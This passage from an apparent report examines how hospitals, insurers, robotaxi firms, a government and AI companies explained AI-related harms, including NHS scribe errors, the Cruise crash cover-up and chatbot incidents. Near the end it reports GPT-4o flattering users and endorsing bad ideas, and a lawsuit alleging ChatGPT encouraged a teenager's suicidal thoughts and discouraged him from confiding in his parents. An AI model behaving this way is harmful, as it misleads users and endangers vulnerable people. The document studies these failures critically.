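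The only explanation of the cause came from Dr Matthew Noble, an NHS representative, who gave it to the journalist, Nolan. Noble called the event a one-off human error. He said a member of staff who checked the summaries had noticed the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, and Nolan mentions no apology from anyone.

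Noble's account explains how the summary got past a human check, but not why Annie produced it. An address in "Health City" looks more like sample text than a garbled real letter. Perhaps the program picked up a test document, or perhaps it filled in a template when it could not read the real letter. These are guesses, but a stray test document might affect one record, while a program that makes up a medical history whenever a letter is illegible could affect a great many. Another NHS worker told Nolan that human slips are fairly inevitable when the software's drafts are completely wrong, and that many elderly or less literate patients might never notice.

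The man came to no physical harm, so this was a near miss, and the practice probably had no statutory duty to tell him anything. But a false record of angina, diabetes and current medication could have misled a doctor treating him in an emergency.

### The missing "null"

Another English patient had a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and some other conditions. An AI scribe left out the word "null", and the patient heard that they had demyelination. The case comes from a warning by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. In other examples Healthwatch had collected, one scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one, another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription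 for migraine medication, and a third recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

The Next Web describes these errors as real sentences written down slightly wrong, and contrasts them with facts an AI has invented. That description fits the missing "null", but the Prozac instruction looks like an invention. The distinction affects what a practice can tell the patient, because the practice can check a dropped word against a test result or a recording, if anyone kept one, but an invented instruction has no original to check against.

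The patient's name and the date are not public, and it is unclear who gave the diagnosis, how long the patient believed it, or whether anyone apologised. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes an anonymous account that may come from the same person, although it does not name the condition. This patient, who worked in health care, noticed a misdiagnosis in a summary and pointed it out, and staff eventually corrected it. The patient found it "very traumatising" to receive a false diagnosis because of AI and then be told that it was a typo.

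Software that has dropped one negative may drop others, and The Next Web counted 27 different scribes in use in the English health service. The patient would reasonably want to know whether the practice had checked other people's notes for the same fault. Calling the error a typo suggests there was no reason to check, because a typo is one person's slip and implies nothing about the next patient. Noble's "one-off case of human error" has the same weakness, although it is more detailed and may be entirely accurate about the person who saved the wrong file.

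### Strokes after sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system to label parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points. Two American women who had strokes after operations that used TruDi are now suing. Most of what the public knows about their cases comes from Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026.

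In June 2022, a surgeon at a hospital in Fort Worth, Texas, inserted a small balloon into one of Erin Ralph's sinuses. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, and that an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to a blood clot. Her stroke became apparent only after she had left the hospital. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation with the same surgeon in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that her carotid artery "blew", that she had a stroke that day, and that Acclarent had aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi.

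Reuters could not verify these allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. Even if the screen did show an instrument in the wrong place, the fault could lie outside the AI, because labelling anatomy and planning a route may not be the same task as tracking the tip of an instrument.

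In September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using certain TruDi curettes (scraping instruments) with one version of the software until they had installed an update, because the tip of the curette could be somewhere other than where the screen showed it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published the recall notice, *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023). It gives the cause as a "software design change" and lists leaking cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences. It does not mention AI, strokes or balloons. The notice establishes that a version of TruDi could mislead a surgeon about an instrument's position, which makes the lawsuits' central claim more plausible, but it does not establish that this happened to Ralph or Fernihough.

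Reuters does not report what the hospital or the surgeon told either woman about the navigation system, and it mentions no apology. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Those records are under a protective order, as is the material supporting Fernihough's claims. Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth was still urging the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery, apparently Fernihough's, to resolve a dispute about evidence themselves. Litigation may eventually give the two women an explanation, but it has not given one to the public or to other patients whose surgeons used TruDi.

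### Refusals in the WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, began a pilot programme called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Doctors there need approval in advance for certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud. In each state a technology company reviews the requests with the help of AI, and its pay depends partly on how much it saves Medicare.

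Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, has a narrowed spinal canal and is in pain whenever he stands. Medicare covered the procedure his doctor recommended, but the reviewers refused a steroid injection that was part of it. His doctors sent more documentation, but the reviewers refused twice more. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* reports that Magnuson learned AI was involved only at the third refusal. "It's a bot?" he recalled thinking. He eventually offered to pay for the injection himself, which would cost perhaps $600.

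Magnuson is the only patient known to have found out in this way, though others have probably had requests refused without learning about the AI. The government had announced the use of AI in 2025, before the pilot began, but a press release does little for a patient who does not know that the programme has handled his request.

What Magnuson should have been told is also uncertain, because accounts of what the AI does conflict. BBC Science Focus presents the AI as having made the decision. Virtix, the company that reviews requests in Washington state, says that it uses AI only to approve them and that a board-certified physician takes part in every refusal, as Fu reported in *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* (2026). An engineer at one of the six companies, quoted anonymously in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, claimed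 that Medicare's own employees make the final decisions and that the AI plays little or no part. If Virtix or the engineer is right, Magnuson's anger at "a bot" was partly misdirected, but he had no way to know that, and after the first refusal he did not know why the company had turned the injection down.

Doctors suspect that AI caused some of the stranger refusals. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, and the reviewers still refused the surgery, citing numbness. A doctor in Arizona requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) describes both cases. The chief executive of the company that reviews Oklahoma's requests said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations (information invented by a model).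 Webb's case resembles the missing "null" in England, since both involve a lost negative, but a person skimming a file in a hurry can make the same mistake, so the type of error does not show whether a person or an AI made it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the agency that runs Medicare for documents about the algorithms under freedom of information law and sued in March 2026 after receiving none. The agency acknowledged in court that it had released nothing, but denied any wrongdoing and asked the judge to dismiss the case, Think Global Health reports.

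The injury in these cases is mostly prolonged pain. The federal standard for a routine decision is three days, but the University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office. In an email to a newspaper, Virtix acknowledged the early delays and their effect on patients, and blamed an unexpected number of requests. At one clinic in Washington state, Yasamin Alazawi, an intern and surgical technician, had to explain the wait to patients, though at first she could not get anyone at Virtix to answer the phone. She told Fu that some patients sighed or began to cry. She could tell them they had to wait, but she was no more able than they were to find out why.

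### An "algorithm failure" that was something else

A 2018 case involved ordinary software, not AI, but it shows what can happen when officials name a technical cause too early. On 2 May, Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's health secretary, told Parliament that because of an "algorithm failure" dating back to 2009, an estimated 450,000 women in England aged 68 to 71 had not been invited to their last routine breast screening. According to a statistical model, this might have shortened the lives of 135 to 270 of them. Hunt apologised "wholeheartedly and unreservedly", ordered an independent review, and announced a helpline and catch-up scans.

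The review reported in December and did not support this account. It attributed the problem mainly to confusion among the bodies running the programme about the age at which invitations should stop. A specification written in 2013 could be read as promising screening up to a woman's 71st birthday, but local services had long followed a different rule. Officials found a large gap between the specification and the invitations sent, and mistook it for a computer fault. The estimated number of women who had missed an invitation fell to about 122,000, and the estimated number of lives shortened also fell.

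Hunt did several things that patients say they want: he told them promptly, apologised without hedging and offered a remedy. But his explanation was faulty, and hundreds of thousands of women heard that a computer had failed them when many had not missed an invitation. He could have announced that some women appeared to have missed invitations and that nobody yet knew why. American insurers also advise hospitals to take this approach when a cause is unknown. In the English scribe and summary cases, staff blamed a person and overlooked the software, whereas in 2018 ministers blamed the software for what was largely confusion over policy. Both explanations were simple and available on the day, before anyone had investigated much.

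### What reports to the FDA contain

Individual stories cannot show how widespread such events are, so researchers have turned to the reports that regulators collect. The largest public source is MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices and found adverse events reported for 36 of them and none for the other 655. The FDA counts malfunctions as adverse events, and the 489 reported events comprised 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

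A device may have no reports because it is safe, because few people use it, or because its errors are mistaken for bad luck, as can happen when an image-reading device misses a tumour. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists general reasons for under-reporting, including failure to connect an event with a device, not knowing how to report, and a culture of not reporting.

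Reports that do arrive often lack the detail needed to tell whether AI contributed to the event. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 (25%) and found too little information to tell in another 148 (34.5%). The share of reports in which AI may have played a part could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%. Even the 108 are only possible contributions, which trained reviewers inferred from short written accounts.

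The coding system does little to distinguish AI failures from other software failures. Researchers sort device problems into 27 top-level categories, and the software category covers both conventional programs and AI systems, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. A frozen screen and a model that misjudges a certain kind of patient can therefore be put in the same category. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether a system built for all devices can capture the problems specific to AI.

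Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115, or about 8%, mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. That is much lower than the 25% from Handley and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. A report can describe an AI error, such as a monitor missing an abnormal heartbeat, without mentioning software, algorithms or programming.

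Sixteen reports concerned Medtronic heart monitors of that kind. The company reviewed all of them and told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to how data was displayed, and had told the FDA that user confusion caused some. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each. Medtronic may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check, and a patient whose doctor filed one of the reports would learn very little from it.

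In the roughly three years before AI was added to TruDi, the FDA received eight reports about the system, one of them involving an injury. Since then it has received at least 100, with at least ten people injured. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the reports alone cannot establish whether AI caused it. The number of operations is not public, so nobody can calculate a rate. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, that would account for most of the increase. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and the 2023 recall asked customers to report problems.

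None of these studies reports whether anybody told the patient. A manufacturer can file a complete report with the regulator, and a researcher can count it, without the family knowing about it.

### Yellow Cards and British doctors

The British counterpart is the Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a suspected side effect of a medicine or a problem with a medical device to the MHRA. It already covers AI devices, but some clinicians do not know this, according to a summary of the 761 responses to the National Commission's call for evidence (MHRA, 2026). We cannot tell from the summary how many clinicians are unaware, because the respondents chose to take part, the point emerged from their written comments, and no percentage is given. One health professional asked for a central system modelled on the Yellow Card for reporting errors, hallucinations and misdiagnoses by AI.

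Better publicity for the device reporting scheme would still leave out many AI scribes, because software that only transcribes speech is not regulated as a medical device. A doctor who found another missing "null" might correctly conclude that the scheme was the wrong place to report it.

*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 were using an AI scribe. Of these users, 45 (32%) said that errors occurred often or always, including 20 (14%) who reported errors with significant to critical implications. Errors were most common when several people were talking, when the patient had a complicated history, and when the consultation was not in English. Even so, 55% of the users thought the scribe's output was better than their standard notes, and 80% said they spent less time on documentation.

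The 32% is a share of doctors, not an error rate for notes, and doctors may disagree about whether an error in every twentieth note counts as "often". The group is also small, and 86% of the doctors in it used the same product. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than doctors writing their own notes. The survey does not settle this because nobody compared the notes with recordings.

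Doctors can report only the errors they notice. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the American hospital group MedStar, says its evaluations of AI scribes found several errors in every consultation. He also describes a simulation in which doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts that contained a mistake, and 75% of the doctors missed it. Doctors may be better at checking notes of conversations they have just had, but if they missed errors at the same rate, three-quarters of the errors in those notes would stay in patients' records.

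### When nobody knows that AI was involved

In August 2026 ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, extended its reporting network to errors and near misses involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network has existed since 1972. Hospitals and clinicians report confidentially, and ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report. ECRI tells the sender what they found and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about hazards. It does not write to the patient, so the findings reach a family only if the hospital passes them on.

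ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. Over the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small, and ECRI does not present it as representative. The share who were unsure matters because these are the people who would organise an investigation and a disclosure meeting.

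Staff who do not suspect the software will end their investigation at whatever human error they can find. The doctor who meets the family may then give an honest but incomplete account, which the family will have no reason to question, and the same software fault can recur with other patients.

MedStar has added a way to mark a safety report as involving AI, and Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing one. Duke also has clinicians who understand AI review some of the reports. Ratwani calls MedStar's version "a weak solution" because staff often blame something else and never mark the report, according to Healthcare Innovation. MedStar is working towards testing its AI tools at regular intervals, which could find errors before anyone suspects them. Such tests would produce performance-level explanations but would not identify the patients whose care an error had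 already affected.

That requires a record, made at the time, of where the hospital used AI. The London patient traced his false diabetes diagnosis to its source because the entry was labelled as Annie's work. Without that label, he would have had only a strange diagnosis and the practice's explanation that it was human error. Such a label takes almost no effort to add, and it does not depend on a busy clinician guessing that software was involved.

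## Cases from transport, government and consumer chatbots

When a driverless car hits someone, it is clear from the start that software was involved. The car also records video and logs its decisions, so its operator can often work out what happened within hours. Despite these advantages, a company gave a false account of a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Far more of the internal discussion is public in this case than in any of the medical cases.

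### The Cruise crash and its cause

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing a downtown street against a red light when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

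Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why, and summarised the findings in a blog post in January 2024. The car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the crash, but it misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over, when it should have made an emergency stop, as it would after a frontal impact. A mapping error also contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise recalled its 950 cars and changed the software.

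A layperson can follow this explanation of the case, but it leaves open why the software misjudged the collision, and Cruise published Exponent's report only in redacted form. Anyone at Cruise who had watched the whole video could have described the dragging without knowing anything about the software, so the software's opacity was not what kept people from learning about it.

### What Cruise told journalists

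Most of the evidence about Cruise's disclosures comes from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The first news stories blamed Cruise for the whole collision and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved otherwise, and its executives set out to correct the stories. Shortly after midnight, the press team drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", which they did not yet know was wrong.

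At 3:45 a.m. an engineer, Matt Wood, posted in a Cruise chat with 77 people that the car appeared to have moved again with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where this was discussed. At 6:45 the senior leaders considered amending the company's statement and decided against it. One participant recalled the reason as being that Cruise would "lose credibility" if it edited a statement it had already agreed on.

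The press team kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at about the moment the car hit her. The head of communications thought Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter asked about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman, and Cruise decided not to answer. The story ran the next day. Cruise kept the false line in its talking points until 13 October. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, described the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, 21 minutes after California announced it was suspending the company's permit.

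Cruise's statement began as an honest mistake, made by staff who were under pressure and had seen only an incomplete video. Hospitals make similar early mistakes, which is why England's duty of candour requires them to go back to the patient when they learn more. Cruise learned more within four hours but decided that correcting the statement would look worse than the error.

### How officials were shown the video

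Cruise briefed several public bodies on 3 October. By then it had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. Notes from a preparatory meeting record the deputy general counsel's view that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". But Cruise planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself", and wait for questions.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees road safety for the federal government, was the first regulator to see the video. Wood presented it from home on a poor internet connection, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. He paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the whole video that afternoon.

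It is still disputed whether Cruise played the full video at its meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an hour later. Most of the Cruise employees there remembered playing it. The officials did not remember seeing it in full, and one Cruise employee agreed with them. A forensic examination of Wood's computer could not settle the matter. Two employees who had not attended told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague who had was relieved afterwards, and one of them recalled words to the effect that "we dodged a bullet".

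City police, fire and transport officials saw the video clearly. They asked to see it again, watched it as many as six times, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, which Cruise confirmed. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting were seeing the full video for the first time, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning". The video could therefore show what happened without further explanation, if it played properly and viewers were able to keep watching it. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency.

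Cruise also had to file written reports with NHTSA describing events before, during and after the crash. The paralegal who drafted the first one said he did not know about the dragging. His superiors changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but did not add that the car had moved again. In a second report, ten days after the crash, Cruise said there were no updates. It did not acknowledge that the car had pulled the woman forward until the third report, in November, and GM had to press it to do so.

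### Conclusions and penalties

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had tried to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video and showed it to city officials on the same day as the DMV meeting, so hiding it from the DMV would have achieved little. But Cruise and GM were Quinn Emanuel's clients, and the firm did not interview any of the regulators who said that Cruise had misled them.

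In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if the company met their conditions for three years. The charge rests on Cruise's first written report, which is harder to excuse than the briefing because a poor internet connection could not have affected it. The admission was part of a bargain and no court tested it, so it does not identify which employee had the intent.

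The other penalties were also for failing to disclose information. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, accused Cruise of giving it incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise first offered $75,000 and eventually paid the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports, along with at least two years of extra supervision (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).

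These three sums come to about $2.1 million. Losing the permit cost Cruise far more, though here the technical failure is harder to separate from the failure to disclose. The DMV suspended the permit both because Cruise had kept silent about the dragging and because a car that behaved this way towards a pedestrian might be unsafe. Cruise might therefore have lost its permit for a time even if it had been completely open, although Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

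### What the injured woman was told

Cruise first told the public that its car had "braked aggressively to minimize impact" (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Mission Local (2024) reports that the woman the car hit was then in hospital, where she stayed for months, and that her name has never become public. She reached a settlement with Cruise, which Fortune (2024) put at between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise would not confirm the settlement to Mission Local, but said its employees' hearts were with her.

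It is not publicly known whether anyone from Cruise explained to the woman its car struck what the car had done. Quinn Emanuel was asked to examine what Cruise had told regulators, officials and the media, and it criticised the company for failing all three. What Cruise owed the woman was outside its brief. In the January 2024 post, nearly four months after the crash, Cruise said it was "profoundly remorseful" for her injuries and for breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public. This is a fuller apology than any of the English patients in the scribe and summary cases are known to have received, though the post also said that the car had "unavoidably" struck her.

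### Waymo in Santa Monica

Waymo, Cruise's main rival, was much quicker to describe a crash of its own, in which one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child stood up and walked to the pavement. Waymo called the emergency services and reported the crash to NHTSA the same day.

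This account is prompt and specific and includes the impact, but it omits the setting. NHTSA (2026) recorded that the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to the Santa Monica Lookout, which quotes federal investigators' preliminary findings, the car had just let a passenger out in front of the school.

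The omission matters because the post compares the car with a human driver. Waymo calculated that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the same situation includes travelling at 17 mph, the calculation shows only that the car brakes sooner than a person, not whether a careful person would have been driving at that speed past double-parked cars outside a school. The model used is peer-reviewed, but the post does not give the inputs, so readers cannot rerun the calculation.

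The post also contains no apology and no sympathy for the child, who had minor injuries. It refers to "contact with a young pedestrian" and describes the event as demonstrating the value of Waymo's safety systems. This may be true, and a child hit at 6 mph is certainly better off than one hit at 14 mph. But the equivalent in medicine would be a surgeon telling parents that most colleagues would have done more damage, which would not follow any disclosure guidance.

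The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating to determine the probable cause, so Waymo's account is not the only one. Waymo and the local police are taking part in the investigation, and the evidence includes footage from a school surveillance camera that Waymo does not control.

Recalls allow outsiders to check a company's promise that something will not happen again. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and said that all of them had been running the corrected version since 17 November. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car passing a bus that was picking up children in Austin on 12 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents reported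 to it had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Nobody has reported a collision with a bus, and people may have started reporting such incidents more often once they were in the news. But NHTSA could check the fix only because Waymo had named a fault and a date. A hospital that tells a family "the vendor has updated the software" gives them nothing comparable to check.

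Waymo also recalled thousands of cars in 2026 after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, as reported in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. California's DMV barred its cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Days later the company filed recalls over closed lanes and over intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. It called the recalls standard steps in its approach to safety, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

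### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between about 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of defrauding the childcare benefit scheme. It often demanded that they repay everything they had received, sometimes several years' worth, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Some later lost their homes, and some marriages broke down.

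From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the officials reviewing an application could not see why it had scored highly. An official in that position cannot explain the selection to a parent, and may well assume that a high score means something is wrong with the application. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

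The model was only part of the cause. Investigators themselves also decided to target whole groups of parents for using the same childminding agency. The ruinous repayments came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019. Even a perfect explanation of a parent's risk score would have shown only why they had been picked out, not why one missing form could cost them €30,000.

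Most parents who asked for that second explanation did not get it. The authority failed to tell them what they had done wrong and withheld relevant documents from them and from the courts. When it released files to some of them in late 2019, it had blacked out many pages. The authority chose to conceal letters and memos that any parent could have read without technical help.

A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The government offered affected parents €30,000 each, apologised, and resigned in January 2021. Compensation has taken much longer. About 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 officials had accepted roughly 40,000 as victims. Many whose losses exceeded the standard payment were still waiting for those losses to be assessed. Officials had to reconstruct decisions from incomplete records up to twenty years old to work out what each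 family had lost, so the failure to explain those decisions at the time also delayed compensation.

### AI companies' accounts of their own failures

Developers of chatbots sometimes publish reports on what went wrong, as software companies do after an outage. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a short explanation on 29 April, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a much more detailed post on 2 May, it said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this had weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no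 test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it called the wrong decision.

Few hospitals have been as frank as OpenAI about overruling a warning. Its explanation is plausible, since people tend to reward agreement, but outsiders cannot check it because they do not have the training data, the earlier versions or the testers' comments. OpenAI wrote the post for users in general. It acknowledged that people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but not that following this advice had harmed any particular person.

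In September 2025 Anthropic published a report on three faults that had worsened answers from its Claude models during August and early September. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the hardware, and sometimes caused the system to drop the most likely next word. Anthropic gave dates and rates for some of this, including that the first fault affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour.

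Outsiders can check parts of this account. The compiler fault was in software that other engineers use, and Anthropic published related code. Users had also complained of poor answers on dates that can be compared with the report. But the percentages depend on Anthropic's own logs. A programmer who had relied on a bad answer in August could learn from the report that such answers were more common that month, but not whether a fault had caused theirs. The report therefore gives a performance-level explanation but not a case-level one, which is probably enough for a few weeks of faulty code.

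### Deaths linked to chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. They had found the conversations on his phone, so they knew what the chatbot had written, in what order, and in reply to which messages. In most medical cases involving AI, the family has no such record.

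On the day the boy's family sued, OpenAI published a post that did not name him. The post said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crisis weighed heavily on the company, and that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. This explanation is directly relevant to the boy's case because he had talked to ChatGPT for months. Researchers can also test it in a general way by holding long conversations with the model. However, the post does not establish that the safeguards degraded in his conversations.

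Three months later, OpenAI answered the lawsuit in court. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted from his misuse of the product, which its terms forbade him to use without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a post the same day, it offered the family its deepest sympathies and said that the complaint had quoted the conversations selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI is entitled to make these arguments, and some may be correct. But in its August post, it had told the public that long conversations can weaken the safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with telling his parents in November that their son had broken the rules.

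In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI devised and graded these tests itself.

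Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four of them over deaths, and the company was still contesting the Raines' case at the start of 2026. In 2024, after the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, his mother had sued Google and Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personas. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, on terms that are not public. Settlements can spare families a trial, but they also mean that no court will decide what the chatbot contributed.

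### How these cases differ from medicine

No law required Cruise, Waymo or OpenAI to meet the injured person or the family and explain what had happened. Cruise's duties were to its regulators, and every official penalty it paid was for failing to give them information. Doctors also have a continuing relationship with their patients, who may need more treatment, whereas the woman in San Francisco had never been Cruise's customer. The Dutch parents did have a relationship with the tax authority, but it treated them as suspects.

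Transport partly makes up for this with stronger investigators. The NTSB has no stake in the product and publishes what it finds, as it did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. No American body does this for chatbots, or does it routinely for clinical software. Lawsuits fill some of the gap, but they affect what a company is willing to write from the first day. Expecting a lawyer to read a statement aloud would explain why a company offers sympathy without any admission, writes "made contact with", and emphasises another driver's fault. Hospitals used to write this way too, and the evidence from Michigan and Massachusetts suggests that they were more afraid of candour than they needed to be. Nobody has run a comparable programme at an AI company, where one flaw can affect millions of users and thousands might use an admission made to one family.

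These cases became famous because someone died, a government fell or a regulator felt deceived, so, like the medical cases, they cannot show how often organisations explain AI-related harm well. They are also a poor basis for ranking the companies. Waymo's post compares well with Cruise's first statements, but lawyers have reviewed 205,000 of Cruise's internal documents and published their findings, and nobody has done that at Waymo.

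## How investigators reconstruct an event when the AI cannot be read

Few investigators get the access that Cruise's lawyers had. A hospital investigating one patient's injury usually has a small team, a few weeks and a standard method. For most of the past thirty years that method has been root cause analysis, a structured review that traces an event back to the conditions that produced it. It is older than clinical AI, but investigators can complete most of its steps without interpreting a model.

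### Root cause analysis and its critics

According to PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), the team begins by collecting records and interviewing the people involved to reconstruct what happened. It then looks for active errors, which people make while giving care, and latent errors, the hidden problems in the organisation that made the active errors likely. In a well-known American case, a patient underwent a heart procedure intended for someone with a similar name. A nurse had sent the patient without a consent form, and an older kind of inquiry might have stopped there. The analysis found 17 errors. For example, the cardiology department used a home-made scheduling system that identified patients by name instead of record number. A junior neurosurgeon who suspected the mistake also did not challenge the cardiologists, because the procedure had reached a delicate point.

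The Joint Commission has required American hospitals to analyse their most serious events in this way since 1997. *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025) describes how the requirement turned the method into a formality that many hospitals carried out mainly to keep their accreditation. They held the reviews in private, so patients, families and even frontline staff could not learn what the team had concluded or why. Behrhorst and colleagues call this a "black box" effect. After an AI failure, a family could be unable to find out how either the model or the investigation reached its conclusions, although the hospital could choose to disclose the investigation at any time.

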